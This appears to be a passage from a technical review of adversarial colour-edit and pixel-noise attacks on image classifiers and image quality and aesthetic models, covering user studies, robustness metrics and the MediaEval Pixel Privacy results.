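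cAdv's colouring network keeps the results natural only if the search leaves it unchanged. In one example where the researchers let the search alter the network, a grey road turned blue, and the classifier labelled the car on it as a tench, a kind of fish.

*Natural Color Fool*, by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, takes its colours from a library drawn from real photos, with 20 colour distributions for each of 150 kinds of object. For a photo of a car in front of a mountain, the attack picks a random distribution for the car and another for the mountain, then blends them according to how much of the picture each object fills. It recolours the photo to match the blend's average colour and spread. It makes 50 of these random picks, keeps the one that most misleads a substitute model, and adjusts it with 15 small gradient steps. It repeats the whole process ten times and keeps the best result.

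Natural Color Fool recolours every pixel with a single transformation, so the overall mix of colours may be realistic even if individual objects, such as a car, end up with unrealistic colours.

*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) describes an attack that searches over written editing instructions instead of colour settings. A language model proposes a new background, different weather, or a change of material or colour. An image editor carries out each instruction, and the attack uses the classifier's confidence in the right answer to measure how well it worked. The language model then refines the best idea, and the search also tries combining instructions. With at most 100 queries per photo, the attack fooled eight classifiers on 78% to 98% of photos, and successful attempts took about 6 to 14 queries on average.

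Song and colleagues also applied the instructions unchanged to 21,500 new photos of the same kinds of object, and the classifiers got around 42% to 44% wrong on average. An instruction that reliably misleads a model is easier to share than a set of curve weights, since anyone with an image editor can type it in. But many of these are not plausible edits in the sense used here. A new background changes a photo's content, and a new material may too, so people's ratings could change for reasons unrelated to colour or style.

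### How the results look to people

Zhao and colleagues compared four colour attacks in a user study on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They first adjusted the attacks to have similar success against black-box classifiers, so that none would look better just because it was weaker. They then chose 222 photos on which all four attacks had succeeded. Workers saw the original photo with two attacked versions below it and chose the one they would find more acceptable to share on a site such as Facebook. The researchers kept the answers of 262 of the 346 workers, selected for their reliability on test questions.

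The table lists the six pairings, starting with the most one-sided.

| Preferred attack | Other attack | How often people chose the preferred one |
|---|---|---|
| cAdv | ColorFool | 74.0% |
| ReColorAdv | ColorFool | 69.7% |
| cAdv | AdvCF | 68.0% |
| ReColorAdv | AdvCF | 67.1% |
| AdvCF | ColorFool | 60.1% |
| cAdv | ReColorAdv | 55.7% |

People preferred AdvCF to ColorFool 60.1% of the time, but chose it only about a third of the time against ReColorAdv or cAdv. So although AdvCF most resembles ordinary editing, it was not the most acceptable attack. ReColorAdv changes lightness more than colour, which often makes a photo look faded, but people seem to tolerate that well. AdvCF did better when its colours suited the objects in the photo. ColorFool often gave unrealistic colours to the objects it doesn't protect.

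The study has two limitations. Workers had to choose one of the two versions, so the results rank the attacks but don't show whether people would accept any of them. The original was also visible at the top of the screen, which may have favoured the version that looked most like it.

ColorFool's last place raises doubts about using a scoring model in place of viewers. Shamsabadi and colleagues used NIMA to assess how ColorFool's images looked, and the attacked photos scored about the same as the originals or higher. Yuan and colleagues also used NIMA for this purpose, and Song and colleagues used it alongside four other scoring models and a check by a language model.

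*SCOOTER*, a later study by Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), tested whether people notice colour attacks when they see each photo without its original. Each of the 346 participants rated 50 real photos and 50 attacked ones from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Three of the six attacks in the study change colour: cAdv, Natural Color Fool and SemanticAdv, an early attack that shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture.

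| Attack | Average for attacked photos | Average for real photos | Success against the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | −1.06 | +0.92 | 14% |
| cAdv | −1.67 | +0.92 | 31% |
| Natural Color Fool | −1.69 | +1.03 | 92% |

People spotted the edits easily. Natural Color Fool ranked first for realism on eight automated measures combined, but people found it the least convincing of the six attacks.

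The result for cAdv looks very different from the one its designers reported. Bhattad and colleagues showed workers an attacked photo and its original for three seconds and asked which was real. Workers chose the attacked version 43% to 48% of the time, depending on the settings, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell. Part of the difference probably comes from the classifier that Fazlija and colleagues attacked, which had been hardened against pixel noise and may have required stronger changes to fool.

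An edit can also be plausible even when people can tell that the photo was modified. Fazlija and colleagues told participants that image filters count as modifications, so a sepia portrait could score −2 and still be normal to share. The ratings show that these attacks don't pass for untouched photos, but they are weaker evidence of whether people would accept them as edited photos. Neither study asked how much people liked a photo before and after an attack.

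### After JPEG compression and greyscale conversion

Websites often compress uploaded photos, so an attack is of little practical use if compression undoes it. JPEG compression saves space partly by discarding fine detail, where most pixel noise sits. Colour edits cover large, smooth areas, which compression mostly preserves. Bhattad and colleagues found that after JPEG compression at quality 75, 38% to 52% of cAdv's images still fooled the classifier, compared with about 12% for two pixel-noise attacks.

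Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern with stronger compression and with median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. Greyscale conversion instead weakened the colour attacks more than the pixel-noise attacks. It weakened ReColorAdv the least of the colour attacks, probably because that attack relies more on brightness.

Yuan and colleagues compared six colour attacks directly by computing each against Inception-V3 and testing the images on a second classifier, VGG-19. VGG-19 misclassified 11.4% of unattacked photos when they were left unchanged, 17.4% after JPEG compression and 26.7% after greyscale conversion. The table subtracts these error rates, so it shows roughly how many percentage points of error each attack added.

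| Attack | No processing | After JPEG | After greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool | 46.3 | 45.2 | 11.2 |
| SemanticAdv | 34.4 | 35.3 | 6.9 |
| ColorFool | 20.4 | 24.7 | 4.4 |
| Colour filter (2020 version) | 12.7 | 13.8 | 4.1 |
| cAdv | 12.0 | 13.2 | 1.1 |
| ReColorAdv | 8.5 | 9.5 | 7.7 |

JPEG compression barely reduced the effect of any attack. Greyscale conversion removed most of the effect of every attack except ReColorAdv, which kept 7.7 of its 8.5 points. ALA should also survive greyscale conversion, since it changes only lightness.

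Scoring models may not follow the same pattern. Compressing a photo can lower its quality score even if the photo hasn't been attacked. Greyscale conversion is even less suitable for an aesthetic model, because it would also remove the colours that people's ratings depend on.

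## How robustness is measured

Researchers can measure an attack on a classifier by counting the photos it labels wrongly. A scoring model outputs a number, and there is no natural threshold at which a change in that number becomes a mistake. Zhang and colleagues wonder whether it is worth defining a successful attack on a single photo at all. Researchers instead use several measures, and an attack that looks severe on one can look harmless on another.

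Two invented sets of five photos show how much the measures can differ. In both sets, the model's scores run from 1 to 10 and match people's ratings exactly before the attack. Nobody can see the attack, so people's ratings stay the same.

| Photo | Uniform rise | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 → 4.6 | 5.30 → 5.70 |
| B | 4.0 → 5.6 | 5.40 → 5.60 |
| C | 5.0 → 6.6 | 5.50 → 5.51 |
| D | 6.0 → 7.6 | 5.60 → 5.40 |
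| E | 7.0 → 8.6 | 5.70 → 5.30 |

In the uniform rise, every score goes up by 1.6 and the photos keep their order. In the reversal, no score moves by more than 0.4, but the best photo ends up last.

### How far the scores move

The success rate is the share of attacked photos whose score crosses a chosen threshold. This measure suits a website that hides every photo scoring below a cutoff, but the result depends heavily on the threshold. The uniform rise succeeds on every photo if success means a change of at least 1.5 points, but on none if it means at least 2 points. The reversal has a success rate of zero in both cases.

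*Exploring Vulnerabilities* takes into account how much room a score has to move. For a low-quality photo, *Exploring Vulnerabilities of No-Reference Image Quality Assessment Models* (2024) counts an attack as successful if

f(x′) > f(x) + γ × (max − f(x))

where f(x) and f(x′) are the scores before and after the attack, max is the highest possible rating, and γ is a fraction. With γ at 0.5, a photo that starts at 4 has to pass 7. This is fairer to photos with little room left, but someone still has to pick γ.

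The average change in score needs no threshold:

gain = (1/n) × Σ (f(x′) − f(x))

*Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues) uses this version, in which rises and falls cancel out. It gives 1.6 for the uniform rise and 0.002 for the reversal. *Beyond Score Changes* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) ignores the direction of each change, which gives 1.6 for the uniform rise and 0.24 for the reversal. Both papers call their measure "absolute gain", so readers can't tell the two apart by name.

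A change of 1.6 points is large on a ten-point scale and small on a hundred-point scale. Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks Against Image Quality Assessment Models*, therefore divide each change by the largest one possible:

share = (1/n) × Σ |f(x′) − f(x)| / max(β₁ − f(x), f(x) − β₂)

Here β₁ is the top of the scale and β₂ is the bottom. In the uniform rise, photo A starts at 3, so its score could rise by 7 or fall by 2. A rise of 1.6 is 23% of the largest possible change. The average share is 28% for the uniform rise and 5% for the reversal.

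### The logarithmic robustness score

Zhang and colleagues had earlier used the same fraction upside down, with a logarithm:

R = (1/n) × Σ log( max(β₁ − f(x), f(x) − β₂) / |f(x′) − f(x)| )

A higher R means a more robust model. With logarithms to base 10, R is 1 if every score moves by a tenth of the largest possible change, and 2 if every score moves by a hundredth. The uniform rise gives an R of 0.56 and the reversal gives 1.50, so by this measure the model is far more robust to the reversal.

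The logarithm gives a lot of weight to photos whose scores barely move. Without photo C, whose score moved by 0.01, R for the reversal would be 1.22. If that score hadn't moved at all, R would be infinite. R can also hide serious failures. It is 1 for a model whose scores all move by 10% of the maximum, but also for a model whose scores move by 1% on half the photos and 100% on the rest.

R does not depend on human ratings, as Zhang and colleagues point out. A model that gave every photo a 5 would be perfectly robust by this measure but useless.

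These differences affect real comparisons. Antsiferova and colleagues tested 15 models against nine pixel-noise attacks designed to raise scores. They first rescaled each model's scores so that the scores before the attack ranged from 0 to 1. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Average gain (lower is better) | R (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 0.104 | 0.986 |
| NIMA | 0.170 | 1.152 |
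| RANK-IQA | 0.184 | 0.843 |
| META-IQA | 0.241 | 1.168 |
| FPR | 2.591 | −0.229 |

Of the 15 models, MANIQA ranked first by average gain and fourth by R, while META-IQA ranked fifth by average gain and first by R. MANIQA's average gain is probably low partly because two kinds of attack that add one fixed noise pattern to every image clearly lowered its scores. Those drops offset rises from other attacks in the average, but count as failures under R. FPR did badly on every measure, and its scores rose on average by more than two and a half times their normal range. NIMA did well on both average gain and R, but none of the attacks was a colour edit.

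The benchmark also compares the distribution of scores before and after an attack, using the Wasserstein distance. For two sets of the same size, this is calculated by sorting each set and averaging the gaps between matching positions. According to the methodology page from MSU, the Moscow university behind the benchmark, a value near zero indicates that the model did not respond to the attack. The reversal is a counterexample, because its distance is 0.002 even though the order has flipped completely. The distance is this small because the sorted scores are almost the same before and after.

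### Whether the order survives

Correlation measures compare the model's scores with human ratings across a whole set of photos. The usual measure of order is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ d² / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a photo's position in the model's ranking and its position in people's ranking. In the uniform rise every d is zero, so ρ stays at 1. In the reversal the differences are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Their squares add up to 40, so ρ = 1 − 240/120 = −1.

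Pearson's linear correlation uses the scores themselves instead of positions:

r = Σ (m − m̄)(h − h̄) / √( Σ (m − m̄)² × Σ (h − h̄)² )

Here m is a photo's model score, h is its human rating, and the bars mark averages. The correlation also depends on how far apart the scores are, but adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it. It is 1 for the uniform rise and about −1 for the reversal. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No-Reference Image Quality Models* (2024) pairs it with the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared gap between score and rating, which does reflect a uniform rise. This error is 1.6 for the uniform rise and 0.28 for the reversal.

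Rank correlation also has a limitation, because it treats every swap of neighbouring photos alike, however far apart their ratings are. The photos in the reversal were only 0.1 apart, about the standard error of an average rating in AVA, so a second group of raters might well have ordered some of them differently. Reversing five photos rated 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 would be a much worse failure, but ρ would be −1 in both cases.

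### Attacks aimed at the order

Most attacks on quality models had tried only to change scores, and Yang and colleagues noticed that this can leave the ranking of images almost intact. In their tests, one earlier attack changed the scores of a quality model called DBCNN by an average of 10 points out of 100, but the rank correlation with human ratings fell only from 0.87 to 0.84.

Their own white-box attack works in two stages. The first stage picks a target score for each photo without using the images. The targets are chosen to be far from the original scores and in roughly the opposite order. Rank positions change in jumps and have no useful gradient, so this stage uses a smooth approximation of them. The second stage adds faint noise to each photo, in small gradient steps, to bring its score close to the target.

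The targets also have to be well spread out. Yang and colleagues give the example of three photos with scores of 3, 2 and 1 and targets of 4.99, 5.00 and 5.01. If the attack reaches 5.00, 4.99 and 4.98, every score is within 0.03 of its target, but the photos are still in their original order. With targets of 0, 3.99 and 5.01, the order would be reversed as long as every score landed less than 0.51 from its target.

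On 232 test photos, the new attack lowered the rank correlation for all four quality models from between 0.83 and 0.88 to between −0.44 and −0.72. The result for MANIQA shows most clearly why ranking should be measured separately from score changes. The new attack and the older one from Zhang and colleagues both moved MANIQA's scores by an average of 29.8 points, but the rank correlation was −0.44 after the new attack and 0.14 after the older one.

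Ran and colleagues disrupted the order with a simpler rule, which needs only the model's scores. Their attack lowers this loss:

loss = f(x′) if f(x) is above the middle of the scale
loss = −f(x′) otherwise

High scores therefore go down and low scores go up. An attack that only maximises the squared change does not control its direction, so it may push a high score higher, where there is little room left on the scale. For the photos in the uniform rise, the two-way rule would raise the scores of A, B and C and lower those of D and E. With the same change of 1.6 points per photo, the rank correlation would fall to −0.1 instead of staying at 1.

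The experiments show a similar gap. On one dataset, each loss moved the LIQE model's scores by 32% of the largest possible change, but the rank correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.79 with the squared loss and to 0.39 with the two-way loss. The two-way loss lowered the rank correlation more in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The squared loss lowered it more for DBCNN on the TID2013 dataset.

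### Several attack strengths

A model may be robust when an attack can change each pixel value by up to 2 levels out of 255 but fail badly at 8, so a result at one strength can mislead. *BiRQA* plots rank correlation against attack strength to show where each model starts to fail. *Robustness as Architecture* (2025) reduces such curves to single numbers by taking the area under the curve for average change and for R.

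The Integral Robustness Score judges a defence by comparing a model with a retrained version of itself under attacks of 2, 4, 8 and 10 levels. Each model's average gains are plotted against attack size, and the score is the area under the original model's curve minus the area under the retrained model's. For example, suppose the original model's average gains are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, and the retrained model's are 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. With straight lines joining the points, the areas are 3.1 and 1.75, so the score is 1.35. A positive score means that retraining helped overall.

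This score measures improvement, because it compares each model with its own earlier version. A fragile model that improves a lot can therefore score higher than one that was already robust. The total can also be positive for a retrained model that handles weak noise better but strong noise worse.

Colour edits have no common scale of strength. For instance, the limit on a tone curve can't be compared directly with a hue shift in degrees or an amount of fading.

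### The 2022 study with viewers

Most of these measures take it for granted that people's opinion of the photo hasn't changed. Zhang and colleagues brought in viewers to check. Their four quality models were built in very different ways:

- BRISQUE uses hand-designed statistics of natural images.
- CORNIA compares small patches with a learned collection of typical patches.
- Ma19 is a small neural network trained without human ratings.
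- UNIQUE is a larger network trained on six rated datasets.

The researchers started with 12 photos of widely varying quality. They altered each photo to attack each model, using four measures of how far the altered image was from the original. For every combination of photo, model and measure, they made 32 versions of different strengths, for a total of 6,144 images.

Fifteen viewers sat at a fixed distance from a screen in normal office light. They saw an original and an altered version for one second each, in random order, with half a second of grey in between. They then said whether the two looked different. The 75% visibility rule described earlier left one version per combination, or 192 images.

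They then calculated the rank correlation between scores and ratings for the 12 originals and 12 altered photos together. Before the attack, the correlation was about 0.90 to 0.97, depending on the model. The table gives the range after the attack across the four distance measures.

| Model | Noise made for this model | Noise made for the other models | R for noise made for this model |
|---|---|---|---|
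| BRISQUE | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.61 to 0.93 | 0.38 to 0.74 |
| CORNIA | 0.01 to 0.21 | 0.86 to 0.98 | 0.22 to 0.91 |
| Ma19 | 0.10 to 0.24 | 0.77 to 0.91 | 0.38 to 0.62 |
| UNIQUE | −0.18 to −0.10 | 0.89 to 0.94 | 0.09 to 0.21 |

Every model's ranking broke down under noise designed for that model. UNIQUE was the least stable, with scores that typically moved by more than 60% of the largest possible change. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its many parameters let it overfit the rated datasets. Yet noise designed for other models hardly affected UNIQUE, so a test using only that noise would have made it look like one of the most robust models.

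The study used only 12 starting photos, though the researchers say they saw the same pattern on a wider range of images. Viewers never rated quality, so the correlations depend on giving each altered photo its original's rating, which is reasonable when people can't tell the two apart. In this form, the method can't test plausible edits, because viewers would notice almost all of them.

### Votes on visible edits

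Entrants in MediaEval's *Pixel Privacy* (2020), a shared research task, had to alter social media photos so that a quality model scored them low but people still found them appealing. Because people could see the edits, the organisers also had seven experts judge the results. They used the 20 photos on which the predicted quality varied most. For each photo, the experts chose the three most appealing versions from 17 entries.

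These choices add up to 420 votes, or about 25 per entry on average. The vote shows which entries people liked best, but three versions win even if all 17 look bad. An entry's total also depends on its competitors and doesn't show how far its photos fell below the originals. The side-by-side choices that Zhao and colleagues collected for their colour attacks have the same weakness.

Even a relative vote is better than looking at the model's scores alone. Zhao reports in *Fooling Blind Image Quality Assessment by Optimizing a Human-Understandable Color Filter* that a colour filter strongly affected the task's quality model but made the photos less appealing. Judged only by the fall in score, the filter would have seemed a complete success.

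### When a model certifies the attack

Some researchers use a scoring model instead of viewers to check that attacked images still look natural. This check is circular if the attack targets the same model. An attack that raises NIMA's score will pass a test based on NIMA however bad the image looks, and an attack that lowers the score may fail even if people see nothing wrong.

Song and colleagues, whose attack searches over editing instructions, avoided the worst form of this problem because their targets were object classifiers. They rated the results with NIMA, HyperIQA, TReS and two versions of MUSIQ. Their images had an average NIMA score of 5.30, second among nine attacks. Relying on that score assumes that NIMA scores strong changes of colour and style as people would, which is what needs testing. ColorFool's images had almost the same average, 5.26, although ColorFool came last in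 the user study by Zhao and colleagues.

Song and colleagues did check the edits in other ways. A language model that can read images compared each successful edit with the original and rejected it if the main object had changed or the result looked implausible. They also used a general vision model to measure how much of the content survived, and a statistical test to measure how closely the edited images as a group resembled the originals. These checks don't depend on aesthetic scores, so they are useful evidence that the content survived. However, the same language model proposed and approved the edits, and none of the checks measures how much people like the result.

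Antsiferova and colleagues estimated visible damage with simple formulas such as SSIM, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images. Such formulas are not trained on data and are harder to fool, but they work poorly for colour edits. SSIM is often calculated on greyscale copies, as in the 2022 study, so a colour change that leaves every grey value unchanged would get a perfect score. SSIM would also count a pleasant increase in contrast as damage.

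### What a test of plausible edits needs

Human ratings of the original photo don't apply once it has been visibly edited, so R and the correlation with those ratings can fall even when the model correctly lowers its score. A sound test needs new ratings of the edited photos and must report the model's score change minus the human rating change, both for each photo and on average.

It should also compare the model's preference between the original and the edit with people's preference. Antsiferova and colleagues describe an older scheme that sorts mistakes on pairs of images into three types:

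- false ordering, where the model prefers one image and people prefer the other
- false differentiation, where the model scores the images differently but people rate them the same
- false tie, where people prefer one image but the model rates them the same.

Invisible noise can only cause false differentiation between a photo and its altered copy. A colour edit can cause all three.

Whether the edit is plausible should be tested separately, with viewers who see the edited photo without the original. Researchers could reuse the design of the 2022 study but ask whether each version looks like ordinary photo editing. They would apply each edit at many strengths and keep only the versions that, say, 75% of viewers accept. Another group should then rate how appealing those versions are.

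The test should also include a comparison that applies the same type of edit at the same strength, but with random settings. If random settings fool the model just as often, the model handles that type of edit poorly in general, and a deliberate search adds little. The results should cover every photo the researchers tried, including those where the edits failed to fool the model, and state how many queries the search used and whether it had access to the model's gradients.

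Such a test would need only 6,000 ratings for each type of edit, with 100 photos, two versions of each and 30 ratings per version. KonIQ-10k took more than a million. If votes vary as much as they do in AVA, chance could shift the measured change in human ratings for a single photo by about 0.7 points, which is too much to draw a conclusion about any one photo. For the average over all 100 photos, the margin falls to about 0.07 if the raters' errors are independent.

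## Experiments that try to lower scores with colour edits

No published attempt to lower scores with colour edits seems to meet all of those conditions, but two experiments come close. In one, colour filters pushed at most 39% of well-rated photos below an aesthetic model's cutoff, while pixel noise pushed every photo below it. In the other, colour filters fooled a quality model on at least half of the photos, but a jury rarely found the results appealing. Neither experiment measured how much the edits changed people's opinion of the photos.

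### Colour filters against NIMA

Zhao and colleagues published the NIMA experiment in 2022. They wanted to help people whose good photos are reused without permission, for instance in advertising. A website that promotes photos by aesthetic score would not promote a low-scoring photo, making it harder to find and misuse. The researchers took 1,000 random photos from AVA with an average human rating above 5 and tried to lower NIMA's score for each to below 5.

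For the colour edits, they used the style-guided version of their filter, hoping that its pull towards an Instagram look would keep the photos attractive. The part of the loss that drives the score down was

L = max(NIMA(F(x)), 5)

where F(x) is the filtered photo. Once the score drops below 5, the search stops. The experiment therefore shows how many photos crossed the line, but not how much further their scores could have fallen.

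| Edit | Photos pushed below 5 |
|---|---|
| Plain Nashville filter | 1.7% |
| Plain Toaster filter | 1.6% |
| Colour-filter attack guided by Nashville | 25.6% |
| Colour-filter attack guided by Toaster | 39.3% |
| Pixel noise (two methods) | 100% |

The two plain filters lowered the scores of only 17 and 16 of the 1,000 photos to below 5, so almost all of the effect came from the search. Someone who applies one of these filters for fun will rarely make a photo lose its "high quality" label.

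Pixel noise succeeded on every photo even when each value could change by only one level out of 255. Nobody would see such a change, so the drops in score are clearly mistakes. The filters change the colours visibly, so it is harder to tell whether a drop in score is a mistake.

Most of the 1,000 photos probably had NIMA scores above 5 before the attack. Zhao and colleagues chose them by their human ratings and don't say whether NIMA also scored them all above 5, and NIMA puts nearly a fifth of AVA's test photos on the wrong side of 5. But if many of the 1,000 had started below 5, the plain filters would have had to raise almost all of those above it to end up with rates under 2%.

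### What the success rates say about beauty

Zhao and colleagues argue that the plain filters' low success rates confirm that these filters didn't make the photos less attractive. But the argument is circular because the rates come from NIMA, the model under attack, and no viewers rated the filtered photos.

The argument would be weak even if NIMA were reliable. A filter that lowered a photo's NIMA score from 6.5 to 5.2 would count as a failed attack, so a low success rate is compatible with large drops in score. The success rate also covers only the plain filters, whereas the attack used different curves, which the search had picked because they lowered the score.

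The new "low quality" label may be correct for some of the photos that fell below the cutoff. AVA's average ratings cluster around 5.5, so many of the 1,000 photos were probably only just above the cutoff of 5. If people rated the original at 5.1, the label is correct if the filter lowers their rating by a little over a tenth of a point. For a photo that started at 7, the same label would almost certainly be wrong. Without human ratings of the edited versions, nobody can tell how many of the 393 photos relabelled in the Toaster test now have the correct label.

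Conversely, some of the 607 photos that stayed above 5 may be failures of the model, though they count as evidence of robustness in the experiment. If the attack spoiled a photo, NIMA should have lowered its score by more than it did.

### Hiding good photos from a quality model

MediaEval's 2020 Pixel Privacy task set a similar challenge for technical quality. The organisers' overview, *Exploring quality camouflage for social images* (2020), gives two reasons to hide a good photo. Search engines may give it unwanted prominence, and developers may collect it to train AI that its owner would object to. Both commonly use quality models to filter photos, so a low score could keep the photo from being selected.

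The teams had full access to the target model, a neural network trained on KonIQ-10k. They received high-resolution photos from Places365, a large collection of scenes, and the model had correctly rated all the photos they received as good. Each team could make either changes too faint to see or visible changes that improved the photo, or at least wouldn't bother a viewer.

The organisers lightly compressed each altered photo as a JPEG, which they had found had little effect on the model's scores, and then measured the model's accuracy. Every original was a good photo, so accuracy was the share of altered photos that the model still rated as good. The jury of computer vision experts judged appeal only for entries that lowered accuracy to 50% or less.

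Zhao entered five versions of the colour filter. Four limited the curve's steepness, and the fifth instead used a penalty that pulled the photo towards the Nashville look. The table shows the results on 550 photos, rounded to whole percentages.

| Run | Curve pieces per channel | Limit on the edit | Accuracy before JPEG | Accuracy after JPEG | Top-three votes (maximum 140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
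| 1 | 64 | Bound of 16 | 48% | 45% | 2 |
| 2 | 64 | Bound of 32 | 33% | 33% | 7 |
| 3 | 256 | Bound of 16 | 50% | 47% | 6 |
| 4 | 256 | Bound of 64 | 22% | 23% | 4 |
| 5 | 64 | Nashville penalty | 35% | 45% | 7 |

All five runs qualified. The loosest bound had the largest effect, with the model rating only about 120 of the 550 photos as good. Zhao had aimed for scores slightly below the cutoff of 50 to leave room for compression, which made little difference in the first four runs. In the Nashville run, accuracy recovered by about ten points after compression, perhaps because many of the photos had scored only just below the cutoff.

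The jury was much less impressed by the five colour runs. By Zhao's count, 13 runs shared the jury's 420 votes. The colour runs got 26 in total, while random choices would have given them about 162.

Zhao's example images help to explain the votes. The better ones look like photos with an ordinary filter, while the failures have far too much colour. The instructions for KonIQ-10k's raters listed over-saturation and wrong exposure as faults, so a model trained on their ratings should mark down a garish photo. In at least some cases, the filter seems to have lowered the score by making the photo worse. Those cases are weak evidence that the filter fooled the model or exposed a flaw in it, and they don't help someone who wants to hide a good photo without spoiling it.

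The 20 photos in the vote may not be typical either, because picking those with the most varied quality scores could favour photos with drastic edits.

### The noise entries

In *Maintaining Human-Imperceptibility of Image Adversarial Attack by using Human-Aware Sensitivity Map*, Shen, Habibi and colleagues (2020) used pixel noise for the same task, with the same model and jury. They trained a network to predict where in a photo people would notice noise. In a street scene, for example, noise on a person stands out more than noise on the background. Their attack penalised noise more heavily in the sensitive areas, so most of it ended up where viewers were less likely to see it.

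A parameter called α set how much weight the attack gave to visibility relative to lowering the score. With α at 10, the model's accuracy fell to 43% and the entry got 74 of a possible 140 votes. At 20, accuracy was 53%, slightly too high to qualify, and at 50 it was 94%, so the attack hardly worked.

Run 1 of the colour filter is a good comparison with the noise because it left the model with almost the same accuracy, 45% after compression. It got 2 votes, while the noise got 74. Shen and colleagues report that the vote included 17 runs, not 13, which would lower the number of votes expected by chance to about 25 per run. The colour runs got far fewer than that too.

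The vote partly reflects the options the experts had. A photo with well-hidden noise looks almost like the original, so they were often choosing between a recoloured photo and one that looked untouched, and they clearly preferred the untouched-looking one. A viewer who saw only the recoloured photo might still have found it acceptable.

*Fooling an Automatic Image Quality Estimator* describes another entry, also an adversarial attack on a neural network, designed to keep the photo's perceived quality high.

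The MediaEval comparison is somewhat fairer than the one on NIMA because it included compression, which usually weakens pixel noise more than colour edits. Zhao and colleagues report no compression step in the NIMA experiment, so the noise's perfect score there may overstate how well it would work on a real site.

### Noise has far more control

Part of the gap between noise and colour filters can be explained without a theory about what the models have learned. In the earlier example, changing one pixel value by one level shifted the score by 0.00001, so one level of noise across a photo of 224 by 224 pixels could lower it by about 1.5 points. If the shift is upwards for half of the values and downwards for the rest, in no particular pattern, ordinary edits of the same size change the score much less because most of the shifts cancel out.

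- A brightness slider moves all 150,528 values in the same direction, so most of the effects cancel. The typical net change is 0.00001 × √150,528, or about 0.004 points.
- A tone curve with 64 pieces in each colour channel sorts the values into 192 groups and has to move each group together. Even if it could move every group freely, a change of one level would lower the score by only about 0.04 points.

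On these numbers, the curve has to shift the colours by about 35 levels, which is very visible, to have the same effect as noise that changes them by one level. The real filter has even less freedom, because its curve must always rise.

The calculation describes a model with no overall colour preference. If a model favours, say, warm tones or strong contrast, the changes to many pixels push the score in the same direction, so a filter can move it more easily. But people may share that preference, in which case the score should change.

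A filter needs stronger changes than noise because it offers limited control, but that can't explain why it affected NIMA so little. With the same limited control, the style-guided version of the filter cut one object classifier's accuracy from 95% to under 9%.

The number of curve pieces also seems to matter less for scoring models than for the classifier, where more pieces made the attack more successful. Zhao writes that both more pieces and a looser bound made the attack stronger in the MediaEval task, but only the looser bound clearly did. Runs 1 and 3 had the same bound, and accuracy was slightly higher with 256 pieces (50%) than with 64 (48%). Each of these runs used only 20 search steps, which may be too few to make use of the extra pieces.

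### Do quality models rely on fine detail?

Zhao suggests that quality models depend mostly on fine detail, while object classifiers also use larger features such as shape. If so, a smooth change of colour would disturb a classifier more than a quality model. This is plausible, since blur, noise and compression marks all affect fine detail. It would also explain why the filter needed such ugly colours to lower the score.

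However, a tone curve doesn't change only the smooth parts of a photo. The slope of the curve in piece k is K × θₖ / θ_sum, where K is the number of pieces and θₖ the weight of that piece. With 64 pieces and a bound of 16, one piece can have a weight 16 times that of the other 63. Its slope is then

64 × 16 / (63 + 16) ≈ 13

Two neighbouring pixels in that range of tones that differed by one level now differ by about 13 levels. Faint grain in a clear sky could become visible speckle, and a soft gradient could break into bands. With run 4's settings, the slope can reach 51.

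The colour filter may therefore have lowered the quality score by changing fine detail. A simple test would be to split the filtered photo into a smooth layer and a detail layer, then replace the detail layer with the original photo's. If the score recovered, the model had been reacting to the grain and banding, and if it stayed low, to the colours. Zhao left the question to later work, and it can't be answered from the five runs.

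### Has NIMA learned stable colour features?

Zhao and colleagues explain the NIMA result by distinguishing robust from non-robust features. Both are patterns that predict the right answer on normal photos, but only robust features still do so reliably after small changes to the image; slight noise can reverse the prediction from a non-robust feature. On their account, NIMA has learned features that are robust to broad, uniform colour changes, so it is hard to shift the score with a filter. Pixel noise can still shift it by altering the non-robust features.

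A model can resist one kind of attack and still be vulnerable to the other. The same researchers trained an object classifier on colour-filtered images, and it resisted colour filters much better but remained almost defenceless against noise. NIMA might have learned a similar resistance from AVA, where photographers use many different palettes. But the NIMA experiment did not isolate the features that the model uses, and two choices in its design could also have kept the success rates down.

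One is the style penalty. For the classifier, the researchers multiplied the squared difference between the attacked photo and the Instagram version by 0.0001. Suppose they kept that setting for NIMA, and take a photo with a score of 5.5. If every pixel value differs from the Instagram version by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the penalty is

0.0001 × 150,528 × 0.2² ≈ 0.60

Lowering the score to 5 gains only 0.5, so the search would get a better total by copying the Instagram filter and leaving the score unchanged. A classifier's margin can easily be several points, so the same penalty would hardly hinder the search there.

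The difference between the two styles fits this explanation. Applied as plain filters, Nashville and Toaster had almost the same effect on NIMA, yet the attack guided by Toaster succeeded on 39% of photos and the one guided by Nashville on 26%. With 1,000 photos, chance would rarely produce a gap that wide. The choice of style seems to have mattered for NIMA but not for the classifier, on which the two guided attacks did equally well.

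The fifth MediaEval run shows that a style penalty doesn't always hold an attack back, though it used a different model and larger photos. Zhao gave the penalty 100 times as much weight in this run, although the quality scores also spanned a range about ten times as wide. Accuracy still fell to 35% before compression, and the photos didn't take on the Nashville look because the search had to prioritise lowering the score.

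The cutoff could also make NIMA seem more robust than it is. Suppose its starting scores were spread evenly between 5 and 6.5. A filter that lowered every score by 0.4 would succeed on 27% of the photos, and one that lowered them by 0.6 would succeed on 40%, which is close to the real results. With a cutoff of 4.5, the same filters would succeed on 0% and 7%. Yet a drop of half a point is large on a dataset where most average scores are near 5.5, and it could move a photo far down a ranking.

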